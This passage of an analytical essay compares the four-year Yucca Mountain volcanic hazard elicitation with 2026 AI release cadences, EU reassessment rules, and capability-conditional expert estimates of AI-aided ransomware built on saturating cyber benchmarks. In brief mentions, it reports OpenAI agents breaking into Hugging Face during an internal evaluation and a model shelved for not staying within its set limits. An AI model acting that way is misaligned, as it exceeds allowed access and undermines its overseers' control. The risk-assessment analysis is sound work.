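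The east side of the mountain was more worrying. Geologists knew of no volcanoes there from roughly the past five million years, but nobody had ruled out buried ones. Perry, Cogbill and colleagues reported in *Updating an Expert Elicitation in the Light of New Data* that young volcanoes to the east could raise the hazard tenfold, which would have put the mean above the top of the panel's 1996 range. They doubted that any existed and interpreted the magnetic signals there as older basalt, broken up by faults and buried by sediment, but DOE had to drill to find out.

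A simplified calculation shows why location matters so much. Some experts in the later study estimated where volcanoes were likely to form from the distances to past ones, as *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis Update (PVHA-U) for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) explains. In their method, a past volcanic event at distance *d* from the site contributes

*K*(*d*) = exp(−*d*²/2*h*²) / (2π*h*²),

where *h* controls how quickly its influence fades with distance. The spatial density at the site is the average of these contributions over all *N* past events. In the simplest case, the overall rate of events is *N* divided by the length *T* of the geological record. Multiplying the rate by the density cancels the two *N*s, so the hazard is proportional to the sum of the contributions divided by *T*. Each newly discovered event adds one term to that sum. If *h* were 10 kilometres, a volcano 5 kilometres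 away would add about six and a half times as much as one 20 kilometres away.

The experts' actual models were more complicated. One expert, Crowe, assumed that future volcanoes would form mainly inside a geological trough, because all the known young volcanoes in the region lie within it. Finding a young volcano outside the trough would have added a term to the sum and also cast doubt on his assumption. A sensitivity study can't fully capture the effect of such a find, because it changes the inputs but not the experts' models.

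### Restarting the elicitation

In November 2003, DOE promised the NRC to carry out a new magnetic survey, drill, and update the elicitation. It said the work was meant to confirm its existing basis for a licence, and it planned to finish the documentation early in fiscal year 2006, which began in October 2005. DOE's 2008 letter to the NRC, *Status of Key Technical Issue (KTI) Agreement Igneous Activity (IA) 1.02*, describes what happened next.

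The update began in October 2004. A month later, the NRC sent DOE a list of issues that could affect the probability models, and DOE finished the new helicopter survey. The survey showed 33 anomalies that could be buried volcanoes or faulted bedrock. Perry and colleagues report that DOE planned to drill ten of them, giving priority to those that could affect the hazard most, and began drilling in mid-2005. DOE finished the drilling in February 2006 and the dating and chemical analysis of the rock in May 2007.

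Coppersmith and colleagues write that DOE reconvened the panel and "fully restarted" the elicitation, with new workshops and individual interviews. They cite the new data and a decade of advances in hazard modelling as reasons. The new study also had a broader scope, covering the next million years as well as the next 10,000 and separating different kinds of volcanic event, including eruptions at the surface.

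The final report is dated 2 September 2008. The update had taken almost four years and finished nearly three years later than DOE had planned. By then, the laboratory results were sixteen months old. The four files listed in NRC's *Transmittal of Second Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis Update (PVHA-U) Report* (2008) total 848 pages.

By then DOE had already applied for its licence. NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report Related to Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes* dates the application to 3 June 2008, three months before the study's final report. DOE sent that final report to the NRC in October (Boyle 2008, *Second Transmittal of Report*). The original application could therefore have drawn on preliminary findings, but not on the finished study.

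In its January 2008 letter, DOE had said the fieldwork showed that geologists fundamentally understood the age and location of the region's volcanism in 1996, and that no finding had called the original results into question. This assessment should carry some weight because DOE made it after the drilling and dating. But DOE was the applicant and had a clear interest in continuity, and it wrote the letter months before the panel's final report.

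Two trial calculations in the final report's appendix allow a limited comparison with the 1996 mean of 1.6 in 100 million a year. The analysts ran them to check how many simulations they needed for a stable answer. An early version of one model gave a mean of about 1.7, and a later test of one expert's model gave 2.1. Both are close to the 1996 mean and far below the 16 that a tenfold increase would have produced. Neither is the panel's combined estimate, so they don't measure how far the panel as a whole moved.

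The uncertainty also remained large. In the test that gave 2.1, the 5th percentile was about 0.08 in 100 million a year and the 95th was about 5.8, roughly seventy times higher. Even after the drilling, a single expert's uncertainty was far larger than the 40% increase cited in the case for an update.

### Full restart or partial revision?

The update gave DOE better evidence about the region's volcanoes, estimates for a much longer period, and a more explicit treatment of some uncertainties. Crowe wrote that the new dating and drilling had increased confidence in the ages and locations of past events. The analysts also followed a suggestion from Connor, one of the experts, to resample the short list of past events repeatedly and recalculate the map each time. This showed how much the results depended on having so few events.

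Drilling and dating could show whether a magnetic anomaly was a young volcano, which experts could not have settled by discussion. The experts in the elicitation had to turn the results into probabilities, so the argument over a full restart is about whether DOE needed to repeat that task from the beginning.

There was a case for a partial revision. Perry himself considered the 40% figure negligible against the existing uncertainty, and the researchers already expected the eastern anomalies to be too old to matter. DOE could have drilled, waited for the dates, and then asked the original experts to reconsider only the affected parts of their models. Some of the groundwork existed, since DOE's report *Characterize Framework for Igneous Activity at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (October 2004) already had a section on what buried volcanoes would mean for the 1996 results. A narrower update might also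 have been ready before the licence application.

Adding volcanoes to a model takes judgment, because the experts were estimating the frequency of volcanic events, and one event can produce several volcanoes. Crowe allowed that two of the buried anomalies might be two separate events or a single event with two cones. He treated three others as one event. These choices affect the estimated rate, the likely size of future events and the map of where they might occur. An expert who revised one of these estimates would have had to recheck the others, which is why the NRC now warns teams to check for knock-on effects.

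The partial revision also looks better in hindsight. When DOE restarted the elicitation, it had not yet drilled the anomalies, and a tenfold increase was still possible. If drilling had found young volcanoes to the east, the experts might have had to rethink where volcanism was likely, and DOE would have lost time by waiting to reconvene them. Running the two programmes together also let DOE choose where to drill with the elicitation's needs in mind.

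The new questions are a stronger reason for a restart than the buried volcanoes are. NRC regulations required DOE to assess radiation doses for up to a million years, but the 1996 panel had considered only the next 10,000. Crowe weighted his models of the eruption rate differently for the two periods. Over the longer one, he allowed for an entirely new cycle of volcanism in an unknown place, with larger events than the recent ones nearby. DOE could not have obtained that judgment by multiplying the old yearly figure by a million.

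Judging by what the drilling found, a partial revision would probably have been enough if DOE had needed only to refresh its 10,000-year estimate. But it would still have been slow, because the experts could not have known which parts of their models to revise until the rock dates were complete in May 2007, two and a half years after the update began.

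## How far behind AI releases would such a study fall?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, on 3 September 2026 and was selling a successor 75 days later. The update of the Yucca Mountain volcanic study took almost four years. How far behind a study would fall depends on how often developers release models, how fast the models improve, and when the study stops accepting new evidence.

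### How often new models appear

The release interval depends on which releases count. OpenAI's release list shows GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup that takes its dates from the developers' announcements, adds GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Excluding voice and image models, these six launches span 131 days and came 26 days apart on average.

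Several of these were cheaper versions of a model already on sale. A stricter count includes only the successive top models in each developer's main line. The dates below for releases up to June 2026 come from a table that the research institute Epoch AI maintains, and later dates come mostly from the announcements.

| Developer | Models counted, from mid-2025 | Days between releases | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
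| OpenAI | GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 Codex, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | 98, 28, 56, 28, 49, 77, 56, 75 | 56 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, Claude Fable 5, 5.1, 5.2 | 111, 73, 70, 42, 12, 84, 69 | 70 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Argon | 154, 93, about 220 | 154 |

The 12-day interval at Anthropic came when the company introduced Fable as a new tier above Opus, which it kept updating separately. The news site 9to5Mac reported Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out on 9 November. Google replaced its top model less often but launched three more Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November.

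OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* uses an even stricter count, naming three new model families in 2026: GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 in September. Even by this count, the releases were only 77 and 56 days apart.

A regulator may care more about how often the most capable model from any developer changes. Epoch AI tracks this with an index that combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Claude 3 Opus then became the first of 17 models to lead between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader, although in some cases a developer's new model overtook its own earlier one.

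Meaningful changes probably come less often than every seven weeks, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the score. GPT-5 led for 61 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.5 to GPT-5's 150.0. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5 Pro runs from 147 to 157, so the two models may have been equally capable. Epoch AI says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

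### Releases missed and capability gained

If a study lasts *D* months and the release interval is *T* months, developers release about *D*/*T* models during the study. The table applies this to three study lengths. The first two are illustrative: 3.5 months for a light elicitation that experts complete remotely, and 24 months for a Level 3 study, with 14 months from the first meeting to the last and ten for planning, writing and review. The 47-month study is the Yucca Mountain update.

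| Length of study | All OpenAI language-model launches (one per 26 days) | OpenAI's top models (one per 58 days) | New leaders on Epoch AI's index (one per 49 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 months | 28 | 13 | 15 |
| 47 months | 55 | 25 | 29 |

These figures assume that developers keep up the average pace of the periods measured.

Suppose a 24-month study had ended on 17 November 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, and had used no evidence from after its first day. The most capable model its experts could have considered was o1-mini, which led Epoch AI's index in November 2024. A 3.5-month study with the same end date and evidence rule would have begun in early August, so its experts could have considered GPT-5.6 but not GPT-6 Astra.

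Counting releases treats a small upgrade like a large one. An alternative is to measure how much the models improve during the study. If a capability doubles every *τ* months, it grows by a factor of

2^(*D*/*τ*).

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that this length was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate (*τ* = 4), task length grows by a factor of 64 during a 24-month study and 1.8 during a 3.5-month study. If models could handle one-hour tasks at the start of the longer study, their successors would handle 64-hour tasks, or eight working days, by the end.

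The result for the 24-month study is very sensitive to the doubling time *τ*. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Over 24 months, a three-month doubling time gives a factor of 256 and a seven-month one gives 11. For the 3.5-month study, the factor stays between 1.4 and 2.2. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can be sure the newest models are still on the trend.

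The calculation measures task length, and a model that handles tasks 64 times as long is not 64 times as dangerous. In the cybercrime pilot, the gang already had an estimated 25 per cent chance of succeeding at the malware step without AI, so no model could raise that chance more than fourfold. Total harm could grow more than fourfold if more gangs made attempts or if each gang attacked more companies. It could also hardly grow at all if the main obstacle were another step, such as collecting the ransom without getting caught.

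### How old the evidence would be

A study's evidence keeps ageing until the next study replaces it. Suppose a sponsor runs studies back to back, each lasting *D* months and using only evidence available on its first day. That evidence is *D* months old when the study comes out and 2*D* months old when the next one replaces it. Its mean age while in use is therefore 1.5*D*, or 36 months for a 24-month study.

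Teams can reduce the age of the evidence by setting a later evidence cutoff, the date after which a study accepts no new information. If the cutoff comes *c* months after the start, the age ranges from *D* − *c* to 2*D* − *c* months, with a mean of 1.5*D* − *c*.

| Length of study | Mean age, cutoff at the start | Mean age, cutoff three-quarters of the way through | Mean age, cutoff on the last day |
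|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 5.3 months | 2.6 months | 1.8 months |
| 24 months | 36 months | 18 months | 12 months |

No team could match the last column, because experts need time to judge the evidence and reviewers need time to check how the experts used it. Even with a cutoff on the last day, the mean age would be half the length of the study, because the sponsor has to use each result until the next one is ready.

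Overlapping the studies would lower the mean age. If a new study starts every *P* months, the mean age is *D* − *c* + *P*/2. With 24-month studies, a cutoff at month 18 and a new start every six months, it falls to nine months. But the sponsor would have four studies under way at any time, each with its own integrators and reviewers, and qualified people are scarce even for one study. Task length would also still grow about fivefold in nine months on the four-month trend.

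### Does every release change the risk?

Many releases give little reason to ask the experts again, though the calculation so far has treated every release as if it did. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, the company trained both models with methods similar to Astra's, to offer the same advances in faster, cheaper models. An expert who had already estimated how much Astra would help an attacker might have little to add about Sol.

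A lower price alone can matter, though. In September, Astra was the only OpenAI model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI first gave it to a limited group of customers. The Russian-language InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models had reached that level by November. By then, ordinary subscribers could use them, and Sol costs a quarter as much as Astra. An estimate of how much a Critical model helps one attacker might still hold after this change, but an estimate of how many attackers can afford one might not. OpenAI also extended its monitoring and tightened its filters, which would lower the risk.

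Some releases clearly call for a new assessment. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. GPT-6.2 Astra then became OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. So at least two of OpenAI's six launches between July and November crossed one of the company's own risk thresholds, and they came 75 days apart. A single interval doesn't establish a trend, but it suggests that important changes are probably too frequent for a two-year study to keep up with.

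The risk also depends on quantities that have little to do with any particular model. A new release from OpenAI or Google doesn't change a ransomware gang's desire for money, its chance of success without AI, or the cost of a day's outage at a hospital. Experts could reasonably keep these estimates longer than their estimates of how much a model helps, but they would still have to watch for indirect effects. For example, if cheap models let unskilled people attempt attacks, the number of attempts would rise even though the motives stayed the same.

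### How often the EU requires a reassessment

European rules already tie risk assessment to releases. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Under its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a developer that signs must explain in a Model Report why it considers a model's risks acceptable.

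| Occasion | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Before it puts a model on the market | Complete a full risk assessment |
| When it has reason to think its case for acceptable risk no longer holds | Repeat the full assessment, reusing what still applies, and update the Model Report; if it changed the model deliberately, finish this before the changed version goes on the market |
| Every six months, for its most capable models on the market | Give the EU's AI Office an updated Model Report, with some exceptions |
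| Every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to doubt its safety framework | Assess whether the framework is adequate and whether it has followed it |
| At trigger points it has chosen in advance | Run lighter tests, which can be automated |

The Code lets developers set the last of these intervals in their own safety frameworks. They may define the trigger points by elapsed time, the computing used in training, the stage of development or the number of users with access, as long as they justify the choice.

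A short elicitation seems to fit easily within six months, but a developer that releases a new top model every two months will launch its next one before then. The Code even waives the six-month update if the developer will put a more capable model on the market within a month, and that model needs its own full assessment before release. The AI Office may let a developer deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late, but this gives experts little extra time because the developer must immediately provide an interim report that includes its reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

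The Code lets developers reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. Developers can also classify a model as "similarly safe or safer" by comparing it with a reference model. Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that the comparison rests partly on benchmark results and that a similarly safe model needs no independent external evaluation. According to Samwald and colleagues, such a model is also exempt from the six-month update and from the duty to publish a summary of its Model Report. The developer must justify the comparison and still complete the full assessment before release.

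This approach makes sense for a release like GPT-6 Sol, if OpenAI could show that it was no riskier than a model that had already passed. It is less useful when a new model is the most capable yet, because a model with materially higher scores on dangerous tasks would be unlikely to qualify. Comparing benchmark scores could also miss the effect of a lower price.

*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that reporting every six months on whether safety measures were adequate was "not risk-based" and would divert safety researchers to redundant paperwork. It proposed updates only after major shifts in a model's risk profile. The final Code moved some way towards this, with framework assessments every 12 months and no six-month report for an unchanged model. Updating only after major shifts would create the same conflict of interest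 as the NRC's update procedure.

The Code sets a deadline that a formal expert elicitation would have trouble meeting, but it does not require one. It suggests expert panels as one of several ways to gather information, along with web searches and literature reviews, and it allows a developer to express its final estimate as a word such as "moderate".

### Could the releases wait?

A nuclear operator can't expect to open a plant before studying its earthquake risk. AI developers could likewise hold back each model until its study was finished, and events in 2026 show that they can delay a release when they choose to. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI slowed its frontier development in August, and Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* suggested that Astra might be its last major release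 for a while. Axios reported that the slowdown included a two-week pause in training models for deployment.

In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it in internal tests. The Associated Press reported the same month that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it was confident in additional safeguards.

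These decisions hardly show in the release dates. OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol the day after the report about GPT-6.1 Astra, and GPT-6.1 Terra four weeks later. GPT-6.2 Astra came 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, slightly less than the 77 days between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 earlier in the year. It is also unclear whether the extra weeks solved the problem. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the new model "seems pretty misaligned to me", though this is one user's impression, not a controlled test.

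In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 eight weeks after Amodei's essay. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, noted that this was the company's first release since METR's third-party report on how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR had published the report four days before the launch, which left outsiders little time to respond.

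Evaluators inside the companies could still help an elicitation, because experts could start work on a model's test results before its public release. The head start might be short. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which launched 27 days later.

Suppose the developer waits for a study before each release. If it keeps building the next model meanwhile, each release comes *D* months later than it otherwise would, but the pace of releases stays the same. The studies overlap, with *D*/*T* of them under way at once. At OpenAI's recent pace, that means about two 3.5-month studies, or 13 Level 3 studies of 24 months each. If the developer instead stops building until each study is complete, the interval between its top models rises from about two months to at least 3.5 months with the shorter studies, or 24 months with Level 3 studies.

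Holding back releases would also not prevent harm from models used internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, so a ban on releasing their models would not have prevented the attack. A rule covering such cases would have to restrict training and internal use as well. The Code's commitments do this in principle, because they cover development and use as well as sale.

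Developers have strong commercial reasons not to delay a release unless their rivals do too. In the week of Astra's launch, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observed that OpenAI had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals less than two months after releasing GPT-5.6. In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launched new top models within ten days. Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI advertised its model as better than Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at a twentieth of the running cost. Fable 5.2 was then eight days old. OpenAI also reports that the average business user's weekly requests to its frontier models rose 3.5-fold between April and November, while requests of all kinds rose 1.4-fold. OpenAI benefits from showing strong demand, but if the figures are roughly right, a developer that waited two years would lose many of the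 customers who most want the newest models.

A common rule would remove much of that disadvantage, because every developer would lose the same amount of time. But it would not bind China unless China agreed to it, and President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The strength of this objection depends on the length of the wait. On Epoch AI's index, Qwen3.7-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 153.2 in May 2026, six months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.4. The uncertainty ranges are several points wide, so the true lead might have been shorter or longer. If six months is about right, American developers could hold each finished model back for 3.5 months and still release ahead of their Chinese competitors. If they waited 24 months, Chinese developers could release comparable models about a year and a half before them.

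Chinese companies also publish some of their strongest models for anyone to download. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released this way in June 2026, scored 152.7. An American delay would keep more capable models from attackers for a time, but would not affect those already available. There is still a reasonable case for a short wait. Two of Google's three intervals in the table above were longer than 3.5 months, so at least one large developer has gone that long between top models and remained competitive.

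## Can experts' estimates be made to outlast one model?

At its recent pace, OpenAI launches about two new top models during even a 3.5-month elicitation. Experts could avoid starting again each time by estimating the risk from any model that can solve a certain test task, instead of from one named model. This is called a capability-conditional estimate. When a developer releases a new model, testers run the test, and the score determines which of the experts' existing estimates applies.

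The cybercrime pilot used this design when it had experts suppose that a given task was the hardest a model could solve. In their later methodology paper, Murray and colleagues specify that the model solves this task and all easier ones more than nine times in ten, and usually fails at anything harder. They also encourage the experts to consider what else such a model could probably do, since solving the task is harmless in itself.

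The researchers chose benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) because testers can rerun them cheaply on every new model. Red-teaming, in which specialists try to provoke harmful behaviour, and uplift studies are more informative. But both are expensive, and their results apply to one model and soon go out of date.

### The pilot's five tasks

The pilot, which Murray and colleagues published in March 2025, covered one risk factor, the gang's chance of succeeding at the malware step (25% without AI). The organisers invited 20 specialists in AI and cybersecurity. Eleven accepted, nine attended, and two of those had to leave after the first hour.

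The organisers split the experts into two groups for a two-hour online workshop. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and give a first estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half minutes to revise it. The tasks came from hacking competitions, so the organisers could rank them by how long the fastest human team took. The table shows each group's average final answer, calculated from the published individual estimates.

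| What the model can do | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse a malicious script | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Exploit a memory flaw in a network program | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Get past the input filters of a Python program | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Escape from a restricted Python environment | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| Break through a web application's firewall | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

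For the three hardest tasks, the published estimates come from only three people in Group A and two in Group B. The headline range of 40 to 65% for a model that masters the benchmark therefore depends on five people.

The groups differed by about one percentage point on the easiest task and by 34 points on the hardest. Group B doubted whether puzzles resembled real malware work. The discussions may have widened the gap, because each group heard only its own members' arguments. One expert in Group B wrote of being persuaded by the discussion to focus less on a task's difficulty and more on whether it resembled a real network. The groups were so small that moving one persuasive expert from one to the other could have changed the averages noticeably.

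Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate each time because they saw the tasks in order of difficulty. Others asked how well the company was defended, how much time the gang had, and whether the model could solve the task reliably or had managed it only once. The nine-in-ten rule in the later methodology settles the last question.

### From one step to a yearly loss

Most of the pilot's researchers work at SaferAI, a research organisation that published a much larger study in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* contains nine risk models, ranging from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. Human experts provided estimates for only one of them, and language models playing experts provided estimates for the other eight. The one with human estimates concerns a ransomware gang of about ten people with roughly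 $1 million in resources. The gang breaks into small and medium-sized companies through their public web applications, steals and encrypts their data, and seeks a ransom of about $100,000.

In each risk model, the expected damage per year is

*N* × *A* × *P* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of gangs or other attackers, *A* is the number of attempts each makes per year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the damage from a successful attack. An attack has several steps, and the attackers have to succeed at all of them, so *P* is itself a product of probabilities. In the ransomware model, the experts estimated six such steps, from getting into the network to extracting the payment. They also split the damage into the ransom and the cost of recovery. With the number of gangs and the number of attempts, that makes ten factors.

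The organisers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI capability, giving four numbers per estimate. That made 200 numbers per round, as well as written reasons, and they did two rounds, following the IDEA protocol. The researchers had already dropped every factor whose probability was at least 85% without AI, but they say the work still takes highly skilled experts "weeks or months".

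The researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, because multiplying the experts' best guesses would give a single figure and hide the uncertainty. They fitted a probability distribution to each expert's numbers for each factor. In each run, the computer picked an expert at random, drew one value per factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values to get a yearly loss. Together, the runs show how likely the experts consider each size of loss. Each run used only one expert because someone who expects AI to help a lot at one step may well expect the same at the next. Mixing experts would produce combinations that none of them believes.

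The following example is invented, and for simplicity it uses one expert's best guesses.

| Factor | Without AI | Model can solve up to task 2 | Model can solve up to task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs (*N*) | 100 | 110 | 150 |
| Attempts per gang per year (*A*) | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Chance of success (*P*) | 10% | 12% | 20% |
| Damage per successful attack (*D*) | $200,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $32 million | $150 million |

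Suppose the best model on sale can solve task 2 but not task 3, and a developer then releases one that can solve task 4. Once testers have its score, the estimate rises from $32 million to $150 million without anyone consulting the expert again. None of the four factors has doubled, but together they raise the expected damage almost fivefold. If a regulator had set a limit of $100 million, the new estimate would exceed it.

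If a second expert thought that a model that can solve task 4 is no more useful to a gang than one that can solve task 2, about half the simulated losses would lie near $32 million and half near $150 million. The average would be $91 million, which is below the limit but matches neither expert's view. A regulator who saw only the average would not know that one of the two experts expected losses 50% above the limit.

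### What the nine experts disagreed about

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the size of the damage, than about probabilities. Their estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the tasks became harder, while the spread for probabilities stayed roughly the same, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 100%. The experts also became less certain about total damage as capability increased, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to cover future, more capable models.

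The experts disagreed partly about what holds gangs back. Several argued that skill is not the main barrier to joining the ransomware business. LockBit, a criminal group that lets partners use its ransomware, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and an AI model that can code well doesn't provide that money. Others thought newcomers could work alone, using old ransomware code that is freely available. The first set of experts replied that victims pay gangs whose threats they believe, and that an unknown gang has no reputation.

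The experts also disagreed about the ransom negotiation. Many found it hard to judge from a hacking test whether a model would help a gang persuade a company to pay. The researchers had no suitable test of persuasion or social engineering, so they tied every factor to one of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench. For factors like negotiation, the calculation still converts a higher score into a new estimate, even though the score may have little to do with the factor.

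A few answers suggest the task was too demanding. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently having ignored the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five tasks on one factor, although this would make sense if the expert thought AI had no effect on it. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as they arguably should. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

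The researchers do not currently recommend using the exact numbers for decisions. They consider the models more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to tackle first. Murray and colleagues report in the methodology paper that they tested one of the experts who reviewed their no-AI baselines. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. It was a neat test, but it involved one person and did not cover estimates for AI models that don't exist yet.

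### How Cybench ran out of difficulty

The design works only while test scores can distinguish new models, and the methodology requires a benchmark on which the best models still score well below the maximum. Cybench met that requirement when the researchers chose it. The scores below come from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* for the first model, from the tracking site TakeOverBench for the next two, and from *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, for the rest.

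| Model | Released | Cybench score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 20% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | 100% |

The scores are not perfectly comparable, because testers sometimes left out a few tasks or allowed a different number of attempts, but the trend is clear. SaferAI's study used scores from October 2025 and came out that December, and Opus 4.6 reached the top of the scale about two months later. According to AI World, Anthropic wrote in its report on Opus 4.6 that the benchmark was "no longer useful for tracking capability progression".

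Once a model solves every task, the test is saturated. A better model can only match its score, so the experts' mapping gives both the same risk estimate. Anthropic has released five more top models in its main line since Opus 4.6. If they are at least as good at these tasks as that model, all five get the same Cybench-based estimate. The experts made that estimate for a model that can only just solve the hardest task they considered, so it may be far too low for a much stronger model.

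Mythos Preview's perfect score on Cybench doesn't distinguish it from Opus 4.6. But The Decoder reports that it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both performed far above the earlier trend in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to AI World, Mythos Preview also reportedly found thousands of serious flaws in real software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. People disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory, and Cybench can't help settle the question. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggeration, partly because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests.

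Even below the ceiling, the mapping is coarse. The human experts judged only the 3rd, 11th, 24th, 34th and 38th easiest of 42 Cybench tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 of the 37 tasks that Anthropic ran. The SaferAI researchers counted the other five as failures, assumed that the model could solve the 20 easiest tasks, and placed it at the 11th. Under this rule, a model that solves 23 tasks gets the same estimate as one that solves 11. A perfect score on Anthropic's later set of 35 tasks would reach only the fourth of the experts' five levels. Interpolating between the levels, which the methodology allows, would smooth out the jumps.

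BountyBench, which uses real software flaws for which companies have paid rewards, has a different problem: it seems to lack published results for newer models. In its hardest mode, where an AI agent has to detect a flaw without being told where it is, the best published score still seems to be the 12.5% that *BountyBench* (2025), the paper introducing the test, reported for an agent using OpenAI's o3. Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry *BountyBench* contains results for only ten agents. The lack of newer results probably explains the low score, which the SaferAI researchers warned made them underestimate the risk. A regulator could get newer results fairly cheaply by requiring developers to run the test.

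The o3 agent's results also don't fit the experts' question, which assumes that a model able to solve a hard task can solve all the easier ones. The researchers had ranked 47 tasks by difficulty, with help from a language model. The agent solved the 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st, and failed 26 of the easiest 28. To turn this into a single level, the researchers added up the ranks of the solved tasks, which came to 113. They then added up the ranks of all the tasks, starting from the easiest, and stopped before the total passed 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, so they treated the agent as able to solve the first 14 tasks. For the human estimates, they used a task that the paper ranks 13th in one passage and 16th in a table. If the table is right, their rule should have put the agent at the 3rd task instead.

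### Replacing a saturated test

Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that the testing company Irregular released a newer test in June, covering tasks such as breaking into a restricted network, and that others, including Wiz and Vals AI, were developing similar ones. These may not last long either. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Axios, warns that tests meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months". The Decoder reports that the AI Security Institute's cyber tests are already saturated.

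In depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a security company makes the same claim about CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model has to reproduce known software flaws. depthfirst also argues that a test can be saturated below 100%, since some of the remaining failures may not reflect a lack of ability. This is plausible, and it means that a model stuck at 95% may have hit the test's limit and not its own. (Scores can also rise because a developer has trained its model on the test's tasks, in which case the mapping would overestimate the risk.)

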